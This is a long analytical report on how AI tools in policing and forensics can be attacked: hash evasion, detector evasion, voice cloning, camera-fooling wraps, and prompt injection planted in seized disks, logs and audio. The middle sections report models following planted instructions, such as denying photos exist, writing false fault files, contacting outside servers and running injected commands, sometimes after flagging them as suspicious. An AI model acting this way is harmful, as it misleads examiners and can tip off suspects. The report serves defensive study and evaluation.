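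Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) attacked NeuralHash in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*. They extracted the neural network from a Mac, which gave them a white-box model, and changed the hashes of all 10,000 pictures they tried. They first counted a change in one bit as success, though a system that tolerates small differences would still have matched many of those pictures. The attack also worked every time when they required larger changes, up to more than half the bits. The altered pictures remained very similar to the originals.

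Three years later, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues concluded in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash were notably robust. They tested 100 pictures, with about 5,000 queries for each. They counted an evasion only if it changed at least 30% of the hash and altered the picture by less than a set amount. The table compares the three experiments.

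| | Jain and colleagues | Struppek and colleagues | Madden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knows | Can see the hash of any picture he submits | Has the whole model | Can see the hash of any picture he submits |
| Queries per picture | Up to 8 million | Not applicable | About 5,000 |
| Limit on image change | None in the 99.9% result | Penalty for visible changes | 0.1 per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 1 |
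| Best evasion rate | Over 99.9% | 100% on NeuralHash | 92% on PhotoDNA, 28% on NeuralHash, 1% on PDQ |
| Forced matches | Not tested | 91% on NeuralHash | 0% on all three |

Most of the attacks failed against PhotoDNA, but a suspect needs only one that works, so the 92% figure for PhotoDNA is hard to reconcile with the word "robust".

The most important difference between the NeuralHash experiments is what the attacker knows. Struppek and colleagues could calculate which way to change each pixel, while Madden and colleagues had to infer it from returned hashes. Madden's team argues that this inference is unreliable because hash bits vary somewhat randomly when a picture changes slightly.

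The difference between the PDQ results is more likely due to the number of queries than to the threshold or the permitted image change. Jain and colleagues' method made 800 queries in each round and usually needed a few hundred rounds, so 5,000 queries would have covered only about six rounds. The other two factors explain little. Jain and colleagues' highest threshold required more than 90 of the 256 bits (about 35%) to change, which is stricter than Madden's 30%. When they counted only attacks that changed the picture by no more than 0.1 per pixel, 73% still succeeded at that threshold.

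Madden and colleagues call their query limit realistic, but they also say that slow software restricted how many pictures and queries they could process. A suspect with his own copy of the hashing software would face no such limit. Because Meta has published PDQ, he could also attack it directly, without queries.

PhotoDNA's secrecy used to offer some protection. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (March 2026), Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel published a mathematical description of a function that matched PhotoDNA's outputs on a large collection of test pictures. The description makes white-box attacks possible, and they concluded that someone could both hide an illegal picture with minimal changes and incriminate another person with a false one. According to CyberInsider, a technology news site, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks affect the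 version in use.

Simple edits can also prevent a match without any calculation. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, found that PhotoDNA is robust to compression but less so to cropping. Struppek and colleagues found that moderate compression changed only about 2% of NeuralHash's bits, while some simple edits changed more than a quarter. Someone who crops a picture may therefore prevent the software from matching it by accident.

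The success rate matters more when a suspect has many listed pictures. Suppose he has 100 and alters all of them. If each alteration works 92% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that every picture goes undetected is about 1 in 4,000. On average the examiner would get eight matches, which is enough reason to look through the rest of the phone by hand. With a success rate of 99.9%, the chance that all 100 go undetected is about 90%.

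### Forced matches and false accusations

Struppek and colleagues also tried to alter innocent pictures so that their hashes matched those of listed ones. They used a list of 20,580 dog pictures as a substitute for illegal material. In 90.8% of 10,000 attempts, the altered picture's hash matched a listed hash in all 96 bits. The change was often hard to notice, though many pictures had visible patches of colour.

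For each picture, the researchers chose the closest hash on the list as the target, which made the attack easier than matching one particular picture. That isn't a serious weakness, because an attacker who wants to incriminate someone doesn't care which illegal picture the software reports, though the attacker does need at least one hash of real illegal material.

*Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (2020) had already shown that white-box attacks could force such matches with many types of hash. It reported that the method worked for nearly every pair of pictures.

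Black-box attackers have had less success, though their results depend heavily on how closely the hashes must match. Madden and colleagues counted a forced match only if the two hashes differed in less than 10% of their bits, and none of their attempts succeeded. An earlier study they use for comparison allowed differences of up to 30% and, using 30 pictures, achieved success rates of 83% on PhotoDNA and 100% on PDQ. That study used between 600,000 and 2 million queries and changed the pictures two to four times as much as Madden and colleagues allowed. *Squint Hard Enough*, a 2023 paper on PhotoDNA and PDQ, nevertheless describes forced matches as efficient to produce.

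False matches can also happen by chance. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2024) report that finding a collision in NeuralHash takes about 2¹⁶ (65,000) steps, instead of the 2⁴⁸ (280 trillion) expected for a hash of its length.

An examiner with the phone can usually tell whether the match is correct by opening the file. If the software reports known abuse material but the picture shows a dog, nobody should suspect the phone's owner of possessing that material because of the match. The risk is greater if police act on an automated report from an online service before anyone has looked at the picture. A reviewer could also be misled by a picture that resembles illegal material, so a careful check would compare it with the listed original.

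The owner of a phone could use the same method to create extra work for police. Hundreds of harmless pictures that match a list would take time to review, and police might mistake a real match for another error. Struppek and colleagues warn that someone could distribute such pictures across many devices to overwhelm a detection system.

### Repeated comparisons as a defence

Police could raise the threshold to make a suspect alter his pictures more. Even the highest thresholds did not stop the attack by Jain and colleagues, but they did require larger changes to the pictures. Jain and colleagues calculated that a messaging system with thresholds high enough to hinder the attack would probably flag more than a billion pictures a day. False matches would be much easier to handle on one seized phone. If a high threshold wrongly flagged 1 picture in 1,000, a phone with 100,000 pictures would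 produce about 100 false matches, which an examiner could look through quickly.

Madden and colleagues propose changing a random tenth of the hash bits so that an attacker can't easily tell whether his last change helped. This reduced the best evasion rate on PhotoDNA from 92% to 27%. It would do nothing against an attacker who calculates his changes on a separate copy of the hashing software without the random element, and it also adds differences between the hashes of genuine copies of an image.

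In August 2026, Sun, Kim and colleagues described a more thorough defence, DualShield, in *Double Down on Defense*. Its first part adds slight random noise to the listed picture and the suspicious one, compares their hashes, repeats this many times and takes the majority result. The second part makes a small optimised change to the original picture before its owner publishes it, so that later copies are harder to disguise.

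The researchers tested eight neural-network hashes, including NeuralHash. The table gives the average share of attacks that evaded a match, including white-box attacks by an attacker who knew about the defence.

| Protection | White-box evasion | Black-box evasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 20.6% |
| Repeated noisy comparisons | 43.8% | 18.0% |
| Both parts | 11.8% | 1.3% |

One of the eight hashes, C-PDQ, is a poor test because it matched every pair of unrelated pictures, and a hash that matches everything is hard to evade. Without it, the white-box rate with both parts would be about 13.5%, so the main result holds. The average rose to 30.8% at the largest permitted image change, but those pictures were visibly degraded.

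Police could use only part of this. They can't add protection to an illegal picture before it first circulates, so the middle row of the table is the relevant result for most known abuse material. The noisy comparisons also require the listed picture itself, because the software adds noise to it and computes a new hash each time. An agency that holds the original pictures could make these comparisons, but a company or police force with only a list of hashes could not.

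The defence makes matching less reliable even without an attacker. With one hash, SSCD, the share of pictures that escaped a match after ordinary edits rose from 0.5% to 23.6%, mostly because of cropping and rotation. Sun and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could force a false match. They found that accidental matches between unrelated pictures stayed about as common as before, but that is weak evidence about whether someone could create a false match deliberately.

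The method mathematically guarantees that no change below a certain size can turn a match into a non-match. This guarantee is stronger than showing that the hashes withstand a list of known attacks, but it covers only very small changes, far smaller than those the hashes often withstood in the experiments.

### Fake pictures that pass as real

After finding a picture or recording, an examiner may need to determine whether it is genuine. Software that detects AI-generated images has the same basic weakness as a weapons classifier. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and Hany Farid showed that small changes to synthetic pictures could make a leading detector accept them as real, even when the attacker had no access to that detector.

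Newer detectors have not solved the problem. *RAID* (2025) provides a collection of altered pictures for testing them. The pictures were generated with four AI models and altered to fool several detectors at once, so that the attack would also work on others. *RAID* tested seven recent detectors and concluded that the technology was not reliable enough for widespread use. Police buyers can use the collection as a quick check, since a detector that fails on it lacks robustness, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

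Some developers have tried a different approach that requires no training on examples of fakes. The detector runs a picture through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Many AI image generators contain a similar component, so their pictures usually change little in this process, while photographs lose more detail. The detector treats a small difference between the original and the rebuilt picture as a sign that AI made the original.

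Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, found that changes too small to notice can increase this difference and make the software classify fakes as real. They tested three detectors on pictures from three recent generators. Attacks designed for one detector also worked on others because they all use the same principle, and the attacks still worked after the kind of degradation pictures undergo in normal use. A second detector of this kind would therefore add little protection, like the second face search in the earlier calculation.

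### Genuine pictures that look fake

The opposite error, labelling a genuine file as fake, would help a suspect discredit a true recording and could lead police to dismiss a victim's evidence. Researchers have studied this error less, but one experiment measured both. *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) describes a white-box attack on a detector that was 99.8% accurate on unaltered pictures. With the smallest change tested, its accuracy fell to 44.7%.

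The paper's published rates imply that after the attack, about 93% of the fakes passed as real and 17% of the real pictures passed as fake, up from roughly 0.2% for each error. When the changes could be five times as large, the first rate stayed almost the same but the second fell to about 5%. The attack used only one step, and perhaps the larger changes resembled camera noise, which would make this detector more likely to classify any picture as real. In this experiment, making real pictures pass as fake was harder than making fakes pass as real. An attack that adjusted the pictures over many steps might do better.

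Detectors also accept fakes and reject real pictures when nobody attacks them. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) examines an older detector that often accepted fakes from generators not used in its training. These fakes tended to have complicated patterns and rich backgrounds, while the real pictures it rejected were often simple or odd-looking. It might therefore reject a genuine security-camera picture of a bare corridor, though the researchers did not test that kind of image.

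Another approach is to record where a file came from instead of looking for signs of AI in it. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), examines provenance records, which a camera or editing program attaches to a file and signs cryptographically. If anyone tampers with the record, the signature fails verification. Some systems also put an invisible watermark in the picture, so that investigators can recover the record if someone strips it from the file.

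These records can also mislead people. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make genuine material appear synthetic or synthetic material appear genuine. For example, someone could use an AI program to make a trivial change to a real photograph, then cite the resulting label as evidence that the whole scene is false. They recommend showing which part of the picture was edited, so that a detective can check whether the edit affected anything important.

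The signature shows who signed the record and whether anyone has changed the file since, but the signer may have lied. Young and colleagues say that high-confidence provenance requires secure hardware in the device and that a conventional offline camera can't provide it. Most doorbell and dashcam footage will probably reach police without a signed record, so a missing record is not a reason to think a recording is fake.

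Police can limit attacks on genuine recordings by getting the file directly from the device that made it. If a suspect supplies a copy with small changes, investigators can run the detector on the original and compare the two. A cryptographic hash taken at seizure can't reveal changes the owner made beforehand, only later ones.

### Cloned speech and voice comparison

In forensic voice comparison, an examiner compares a recording of an unknown speaker, such as a threatening voicemail, with speech from a known person. The examiner doesn't simply announce a match. As *CoLMbo-SV* (2026) explains, the standard approach is to calculate how probable the observed similarities and differences are under two competing explanations:

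likelihood ratio = P(observations, if the speaker is the same) ÷ P(observations, if the speakers are different).

A ratio of 1,000 means the observations are 1,000 times as probable if the same person spoke in both recordings as if different people did. As with a face match, the chance that the suspect left the message also depends on the other evidence.

*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) argues that examiners must now consider a third explanation, that somebody used voice-cloning software to imitate the suspect. The two recordings may share properties of the same voice even if the suspect never spoke the words, and comparing them does not show how those properties got into the recording.

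Suppose an examiner would find the observed degree of similarity 80% of the time if the suspect left the voicemail, 0.08% of the time if another man did, and 60% of the time if someone cloned the suspect's voice. The likelihood ratio favoring the suspect is 1,000 when the alternative is another man but only about 1.3 when it is a clone. Suppose also that the other evidence gives a 10% chance that it was the suspect, an 89% chance that it was another man and a 1% chance that it was a clone. The voice comparison then raises the chance that it was the suspect to about 92%, compared with about 99% if cloning were impossible. Nearly all of the remaining 8% is the chance that it was a clone, although that was initially the least likely explanation.

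These figures are illustrative. A real case would need measurements of how closely voice clones resemble the particular speaker, which the arguments about cloning don't provide. The chance that someone made a clone must be estimated from other evidence in the investigation, such as whether an enemy had recordings of the suspect and access to the phone that left the message.

Measuring several attributes of a voice doesn't necessarily solve this. *CoLMbo-SV* describes a method that calculates a likelihood ratio for each attribute and multiplies the ratios, assuming the attributes are independent. If three attributes each give a ratio of 10, the combined ratio is 1,000. A clone might reproduce all three at once, so multiplying would make one successful imitation look like three independent pieces of evidence.

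An overall error rate can also mislead an examiner about a particular suspect. *CoLMbo-SV* cites a 2024 study of a forensic system that performed well overall but much worse for a minority of speakers. Similarly, *The Voiceprint Fallacy* cites a 2025 study in which the acoustic differences between real and cloned speech varied from person to person.

Most deepfake detectors look for general signs of synthetic speech without considering whose voice it is. As a possible defence, an examiner could collect genuine recordings of the suspect, clone his voice, and test whether the disputed recording is more like the genuine recordings or the clones. The result would depend on having the right cloning software, since an attacker might have used a different program.

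## Experiments on language models that read evidence

Prompt injection can give a language model a new task, because the model may follow instructions in a suspect's files. A weapons classifier may give a seized picture the wrong score, but words in the picture can't change its task.

Most research on prompt injection concerns web pages, emails and other material that is usually harmless. Seized evidence suits the attack better because the suspect may have written most of it and has a reason to mislead whoever reads it, and the examiner has to read it closely. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats everything on a seized device as potentially hostile.

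*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) identifies 15 possible policing tasks for language models in England and Wales, many of them already in trials. These include summarising intelligence reports and finding passages where witness statements corroborate each other. It also lists prompt attacks among 17 risks, but in its examples the attacker is somebody using the tool, such as a person who gets round its built-in instructions. A suspect could also attack the tool without having access to it, by planting text in his own files.

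### What each reader sees

Breitinger and colleagues describe four roles for a model. It can turn an examiner's questions into commands for ordinary forensic software, summarise large collections such as chat logs, or interpret their content, for example by reconstructing a timeline. It can also act as an agent that plans an analysis and carries it out by calling other programs. The possible damage depends on what the examiner allows the model to do. Any model can give a wrong answer, but one that can write files or use the network can also affect the examiner's computer.

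Breitinger and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reader: software that follows fixed rules, the human examiner and the model. These readers may get different content from the same file, which the researchers call a perception gap. White text on a white page is invisible to an examiner who opens the document, but software extracts it with the rest of the text and passes it to the model. A photograph is visible to the examiner but not to a model that can process only text. Human review does not protect against text that the model reads and the examiner never sees.

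The experiments also distinguish false claims from instructions. A forged chat that gives the suspect an alibi is a claim, and it could mislead a detective as easily as a model. An instruction to leave a file out of a summary affects only a reader that obeys it. Some sentences can work as either. For example, if a note says that somebody has already checked a folder and found nothing relevant, an examiner can still look in the folder, but a model may not open it.

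Software that scans evidence for instructions won't detect a false statement that contains none, but false statements don't always mislead models. Breitinger and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which researchers falsely stated in comments in computer code that the code had already been audited. The comments made no significant difference to the verdicts of eight models checking the code.

### Three attacks from a seized disk

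For their demonstrations, the researchers built copies of imaginary suspects' disks and planted notes in them. They opened the copies in Autopsy, a forensic program, and connected Autopsy to a language model running on the examiner's computer. The connection gave the model 18 functions for reading the case and none for changing it. The notes were plain text in ordinary files, and the researchers did not try to hide them.

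One disk contained two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note presented as the output of an automatic picture classifier. The note labeled the animals as triceratopses and included an instruction to disregard the earlier label. When the examiner asked whether the case contained any pictures classified as rhinos, the model answered no and cited the note. It could not check the photographs because the connection delivered every file as text.

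An examiner would probably doubt that answer, because the triceratops is extinct. If a note made the model describe a real pistol as a replica, the error would be harder to spot, and automation bias might lead the examiner to accept the answer without opening the picture.

Another note said that the disk copy had a serious fault and told the model to record this in the examiner's working folder. For this test, the researchers had connected the model to a program that could write files. The suspect couldn't have known the folder's name, but the model searched for a place where it could write and created a file there reporting the false error. A defence lawyer might use the file to question everything on the disk. Police could respond by recalculating the copy's cryptographic hash to show that the copy hadn't changed since they made it.

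The last note contained an instruction for the model to register its review by contacting a web address before answering. The examiner had allowed network access, and the request reached the researchers' server. In a real case, such a request could warn a suspect or accomplices that police were examining the device. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that the note might be an attack, but the model made the request anyway.

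Each reported result is a single run on gemma-4-12b, a small open model. One run shows that the attacks are possible, because a model is unlikely to write that particular file or contact that address by chance, but it does not give a success rate. In wider testing, all three attacks also worked on gemma-4-26b, and one or two worked on each of three other small models. The researchers did not test commercial forensic products or large commercial models.

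### What has to go right for the attacker

The attack works only if the model opens the note, and in many cases it didn't. Some runs failed because the model never found the photographs or listed files without reading them. A model that did read the note might still treat it as untrusted. Breitinger and colleagues found that the note fooled larger models less often. They suggest the attack works best on a model capable enough to find the note but not enough to recognise the deception.

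A suspect could improve his chances by planting many copies of a note. Suppose an agent opens 1 file in every 100, chosen at random. It would read a single note 1% of the time, but at least one of 200 copies about 87% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Real agents don't choose files at random, and an examiner would be more likely to notice 200 copies. The extra copies also wouldn't help much against a model that detects the trick, since it would probably detect it in every copy.

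The examiner's settings matter too. By default, LM Studio, the program that ran the model, asked for approval before each action, but the examiner could allow all actions with one click. An examiner might well do so after approving dozens of harmless requests to read files. The rhinoceros note, however, required only permission to read files.

The suspect also has to expect that a model will read his files. If he can guess which commercial product police use, he may be able to test an attack on it beforehand, because every customer gets the same built-in instructions. The vendor could stop that attack from working by changing those instructions in the next version.

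### Larger experiments with computer logs

Two studies of computer logs report success rates, which the disk demonstrations lack. Logs resemble seized evidence because attackers write part of them. A website may log whatever a visitor types, including an attempt to break in, and a security team may then ask a model to review the log.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested gpt-4o-mini, an older and fairly small OpenAI model, on synthetic logs. They planted text in 120 records of attacks in each test. Crude commands to ignore earlier instructions never made the model classify an attack as harmless. False claims to be a security administrator did so in 68% of records when the system had no defence.

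Summaries were more vulnerable. Text that imitated the end of the record, followed by a harmless verdict, distorted 96% of them. Text made to look encoded distorted none, so the model was not generally poor at summarising attacks.

According to Pandey and Bhujang, the distorted summaries usually left out the attack or played it down, rather than explicitly labelling it harmless. The one example they print does include such a label, so their count of these labels may be too low. Omissions would be a serious problem when examining a seized phone, because a summary that leaves out an incriminating message may contain no false statement for an examiner to catch.

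The researchers also tried three simple defences: marking the log contents as untrusted data, combining this marking with a filter for suspicious words, and combining it with a requirement that the model's output fit a fixed form. The table gives the success rates of the two strongest attacks and the average across all attacks and tasks.

| Defence | False authority, classification | Imitation ending, summary | Average of all tests |
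|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Marking | 15% | 75% | 17.3% |
| Marking and word filter | 22% | 27% | 13.2% |
| Marking and fixed form | 33% | 38% | 11.8% |

The fixed form has the lowest average, but the word filter did better against both attacks shown. The average includes attacks that rarely worked, which a capable attacker would not choose.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that could run commands. Shah gave eight models 32 logs and error reports containing planted commands, five times each. He recorded which commands the models tried to run, but let none take effect. He also gave them ten harmless logs to see how often they would run something dangerous without a planted command. The table shows five of the models.

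| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran it when told only to report | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command after a harmless log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Telling the models to report their findings without making changes worked well for all of them except Llama. That is encouraging for forensic work, where an agent seldom needs to change anything. But Shah measured only the agents' actions, so his results don't show whether the planted text also distorted their reports.

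Claude Sonnet never ran a planted command, but it ran other dangerous commands in 19.4% of trials. It ran none after harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it. Claude Opus ran dangerous commands about as often after harmless logs as after logs with planted text, so some of its commands may have had nothing to do with the attack.

Attacks sometimes worked even when the model recognised them. Opus flagged 80% of the planted texts as suspicious and Sonnet flagged 72%, yet both sometimes ran dangerous commands. Gemini removed a suspicious web address from one planted command and then ran the rest. The model in Breitinger and colleagues' network test also identified the note as a possible attack before following it.

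Model size doesn't reliably predict vulnerability either. Llama 3.3 70B was the most vulnerable of the models Shah tested, although it is much larger than the ones in the disk demonstrations. A police buyer would need to test the specific model and its settings.

Separate filters that screen a model's input did little to help. Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, although both caught the texts when they were presented without the surrounding log. A filter that catches instructions on their own may therefore miss them in a long chat or a realistic work document.

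### Protecting the computer and the conclusion

Disconnecting the forensic computer from the internet would have stopped the request that could alert a suspect. Breitinger and colleagues also recommend letting the model write only to a folder for that case and preventing it from overwriting files. Shah suggests requiring human approval for changes and using software to block high-risk commands. These precautions limit what a manipulated model can do, but it can still give the examiner a wrong answer.

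Breitinger and colleagues tested only one of their proposed remedies, letting the model see the photographs. It worked for one of the two models they tried, Gemma-4-12b, which gave the correct answer and identified the contradiction between the note and the pictures. The remedy also helps only when the truth is visible in a picture. For example, it can't disprove a false claim about who used a phone if the photographs don't show the user.

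The evidence on marking material as untrusted is mixed. Breitinger and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which marking cut the success rate of attacks from over 50% to below 2%. In Pandey and Bhujang's summary test, marking cut the success rate of imitation endings only from 96% to 75%. The experiments used different attacks and ways of marking, so neither figure predicts how well a police system would resist attacks.

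Breitinger and colleagues suggest testing the whole system with a known instruction before processing the evidence. If the model follows the instruction, the setup is vulnerable. Even if the model ignores it, a suspect's differently worded instruction may still work.

An examiner could also have the model assess each file in a separate session. A note in one file then couldn't change how the model describes another, although it could still affect the description of its own file. Separate sessions would make the model less useful for connecting events across a case. A simpler check is to run a keyword search for important names and compare the results with the model's summary, because the search software can't follow instructions in the evidence.

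### Speech and noise on a body camera

Axon's Draft One writes its reports from the recorded dialogue alone and doesn't process the video, according to the digital rights group EFF. If someone near the camera shouts that a man has a gun, the model can't detect that his hands are empty.

EFF asks whether a draft would report an officer's shout about a gun as something the officer said or as the fact that the suspect was armed. Its main concern is officers who try to shape the record, but a bystander's false accusation could enter a report in the same way. Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2025), most of them Axon employees, acknowledge in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* that transcription software can assign one person's words to another. A suspect's lie might therefore appear as an officer's observation. Words from someone who isn't present can also affect a report. A film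 playing in the background reportedly led one system to write that an officer had turned into a frog, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*.

Someone could also speak an instruction aimed at the model, and it would appear in the transcript as ordinary text, like the planted text in a log. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, false claims of authority distorted 49% of undefended summaries, and a person could make such a claim aloud. Imitation endings worked better, but they rely on symbols that might not survive transcription. The officer would probably hear the instruction too, so this attack is easier to notice than a note hidden on a phone.

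Specially designed noise could be harder to notice. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) had full access to the model they attacked, Qwen2-Audio, which processes sound directly. When they played the noise from a laptop and recorded it on a phone, their best version made the model produce a chosen phrase in all ten outputs.

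The researchers also added noise designed to cause transcription errors to speech files. The louder version produced a word error rate of 55%, compared with 21% for random noise of similar strength. Much of the damage therefore came from the design of the noise rather than its volume.

A body camera's audio processing might happen to defeat the attack. The recorded noise stopped producing the chosen phrase when the researchers compressed it or changed its sampling rate, the number of times per second the sound is measured. They warn that an attacker who expected such processing could prepare for it.

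In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (April 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues disguised malicious changes to audio as natural echoes. They report average success rates of 79% to 96% on 13 models and made voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft take unauthorised actions. The attacker needed the internal details of the target model or a closely related one, and had to alter the audio supplied to the target. A third party who gives police a recording could alter the audio more easily than a suspect standing in front of an officer.

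These models take in sound directly, whereas the model in Draft One reads a transcript. To plant an instruction in Draft One with noise, an attacker would have to make the transcription software write words that nobody spoke, and the model would then have to follow them. Those words would remain in the transcript, where someone could compare them with the recording.

The flyingpenguin blog post *AudioHijack says there’s no cheap fix to Kermit exploit in Police AI* argues that Chen and colleagues' findings apply to Draft One. But no one appears to have published a test of whether hostile speech or crafted noise can steer a police report-writing product. Kulkarni and colleagues evaluated the quality of 113 pairs of reports, written with and without their system, but report no such attacks. Stanley (2026) notes in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, an American Civil Liberties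 Union article, that outsiders know little about Draft One's models and instructions. An outside attacker would therefore have to rely largely on guesswork, but the secrecy also makes independent testing harder.

Ordinary noise already causes transcription errors. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) found that WhisperAI, a transcription system, worked well on routine traffic stops but repeated phrases or missed important details in chaotic scenes. Someone who wants to make a report incomplete may only need to play a loud radio nearby.

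Axon's main safeguard is the officer who checks the draft. Kulkarni and colleagues say the model leaves marked gaps where it needs more information, and that the officer must edit every gap and sign the report before submitting it. EFF says officers can quickly delete these markers. A false statement that fits the story may not produce a gap. EFF also found no record of whether the officer or the AI introduced an error, so an investigator who suspects manipulation would have to compare the finished report with the original recording.

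## Tests on deployed cameras and commercial products

An attack that works in a laboratory may fail on a commercial product because the vendor's model differs from the surrogate models used to develop the attack, or because the product has other checks around the model. The only way to find out is to test the product itself. The phone-screen attack on a commercial face recognition camera and the attack on Image Analyzer's weapons classifier are good examples of such tests, because the researchers reported success rates and compared their attacks with weaker ones. Public demonstrations get more press coverage but usually include far fewer measurements.

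### A patterned car and one Flock camera

In August 2026, security researcher Bill Swearingen presented a project called noRecognition at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. He and Donut Media, an automotive YouTube channel, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a Flock camera. Cluley (2026) reports in *An "invisible" car?* that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing.

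Swearingen's software had run about 31 million simulated tests to find patterns that lower a detector's confidence, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). The number of tests does not measure how reliably the patterns work on a road.

Donut Media's video, released around the start of September, makes the test look less impressive than the first reports did. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the software identified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with over 90% confidence. It still detected the car after the team wrapped the body, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

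The unwrapped car is a useful control because it shows the camera was working and could recognise a Yaris. But the press accounts don't mention a test with a plain wrap over the same panels and windows. Covering the windows makes a car look less like a car, whatever is printed on the wrap, so it is unclear how much the pattern contributed.

Swearingen says the camera doesn't save a photo if its confidence is below 75%. If he is right, the wrap only had to lower the score from just over 90% to just under 75%, and a change of light or angle might have raised it again. Flock could also lower the threshold, although the cameras would then record more things that aren't vehicles.

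### Eleven models, but no universal pattern

TechSpot reports that Swearingen claims his patterns can defeat all 11 open-source models he has tested. He told Fast Company Middle East in *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) that he had beaten each model but was still looking for a single pattern that works on many at once. The Czech site Centrum.cz also reports that, by the project's own account, no single pattern reliably fools all 11. Someone would therefore need to know which model a camera runs to know which pattern to use.

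The 11 models may also have little to do with cars. TechSpot says they include software used in systems associated with Flock plate readers, Axon body cameras and Clearview AI. But *DarkCogswell* (2026), a summary of the project's research on the amateur radio blog hamradio.my, lists five person detectors, four face detectors and two face recognition models, with no vehicle or plate detector. The blog is an enthusiastic second-hand source and may be wrong. If the list is right, the simulated tests measured how well patterns hide people, and the Yaris was an attempt to apply the same idea to a car. That could work, since general-purpose detectors often use one network to recognise both people and cars.

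The blog's most relevant result comes from a person detector extracted from commercial surveillance cameras. In simulation, full-coverage garments hid the wearer from the detector in 148 of 240 tests (61.7%). The project reportedly compares each pattern with a solid black garment of the same size, which is good practice, but the blog doesn't include the black garment's result for these tests.

### How much one pass proves

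One successful pass proves that the camera can fail in those conditions, which is enough to refute a claim that nobody can fool it. It says little about how often the wrap would work. If the wrap worked only 5% of the time, a single pass would still succeed 1 time in 20, so at the usual 95% confidence level one success shows only that the true rate is at least 5%. If a car makes n independent passes and the camera misses all of them, the lowest success rate that the result supports is

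0.05^(1/n).

| Passes in a row with no detection | Lowest success rate supported |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 60 | 95% |

This assumes that the team decides on the number of passes beforehand and reports them all. If a wrap works 20% of the time and the team makes five passes, they have about a 67% chance of getting at least one success to show on video. The noRecognition team also changed the wrap until the camera stopped triggering. That is a sensible way to find a wrap that works, but measuring how well it works would require a fresh series of passes.

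In August, Centrum.cz noted that the team had published no raw logs, complete video or independent audit. The Donut Media video has since provided some of the missing evidence, but it comes from the same team, and no one appears to have repeated the test independently. Flock does not appear to have responded to the test. Anderson reports that its chief executive told people with concerns about the cameras to take them to their city council, but he was talking about vandalism.

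The press accounts also don't give the car's speed or its distance from the camera. A wrap that works on one daylight approach may fail at night or on a camera that sees the car from behind.

### What the camera may still have stored

Cluley's statement that the camera recorded the wrapped car conflicts with Swearingen's claim that it saves no photo below 75% confidence. If the pictures exist, a detective can look through those taken around the time of a crime or run another detector on them. Otherwise, that camera holds no evidence that the car passed.

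Hackers removed a Flock camera from above a road and copied its data, which WIRED and 404 Media jointly investigated. According to The Blaze's summary of the investigation, *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026), the camera takes roughly 28 to 100 photographs when something moves into view, scans them and crops out the parts it needs. Flock's servers then identify the plate number and the type of vehicle.

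If the camera that the wrapped Yaris passed was a similar model, it probably photographed the car, because this camera takes photographs before it looks for a vehicle. This doesn't show how long a camera keeps photographs in which it detects nothing. The logs record about 27,000 failures to save a full-resolution image because the storage was full, so the photographs may not last long.

The car is also harder to hide across so many photographs. Similarly, the patterned outfit hid its wearer in most video frames, but it did so throughout the clip in fewer than half the clips. The camera's software detects number plates as well as vehicles, and noRecognition leaves the plate uncovered. A wrap could therefore hide the car while the camera still found the plate, although this reportedly didn't happen in the test.

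A missing record may have nothing to do with a wrap. The logs also show crashes and reboots, and a camera that is restarting would miss any car. A tester could check for this by alternating passes with and without the wrap.

### Scarecrow has not faced a real plate reader

Max Harari's Scarecrow project tries to hide the number plate instead of the car. It generates a grey pattern for a frame around the plate and leaves the characters readable to people. The Blaze (2026) reports that the pattern reduced a detector's confidence from 0.84 to 0.00, which the project describes as "full evasion".

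That fall happened in simulation, so it is weaker evidence about police cameras than the Yaris test, even though it sounds more decisive. The software varied the angle, brightness, blur and distance of the plate. Harari says he has not tested the frame on a Flock camera, though he expects it to work on different hardware and models. The face-paint experiment is a reason not to assume it will, because the paint worked far less well on real faces than in simulation.

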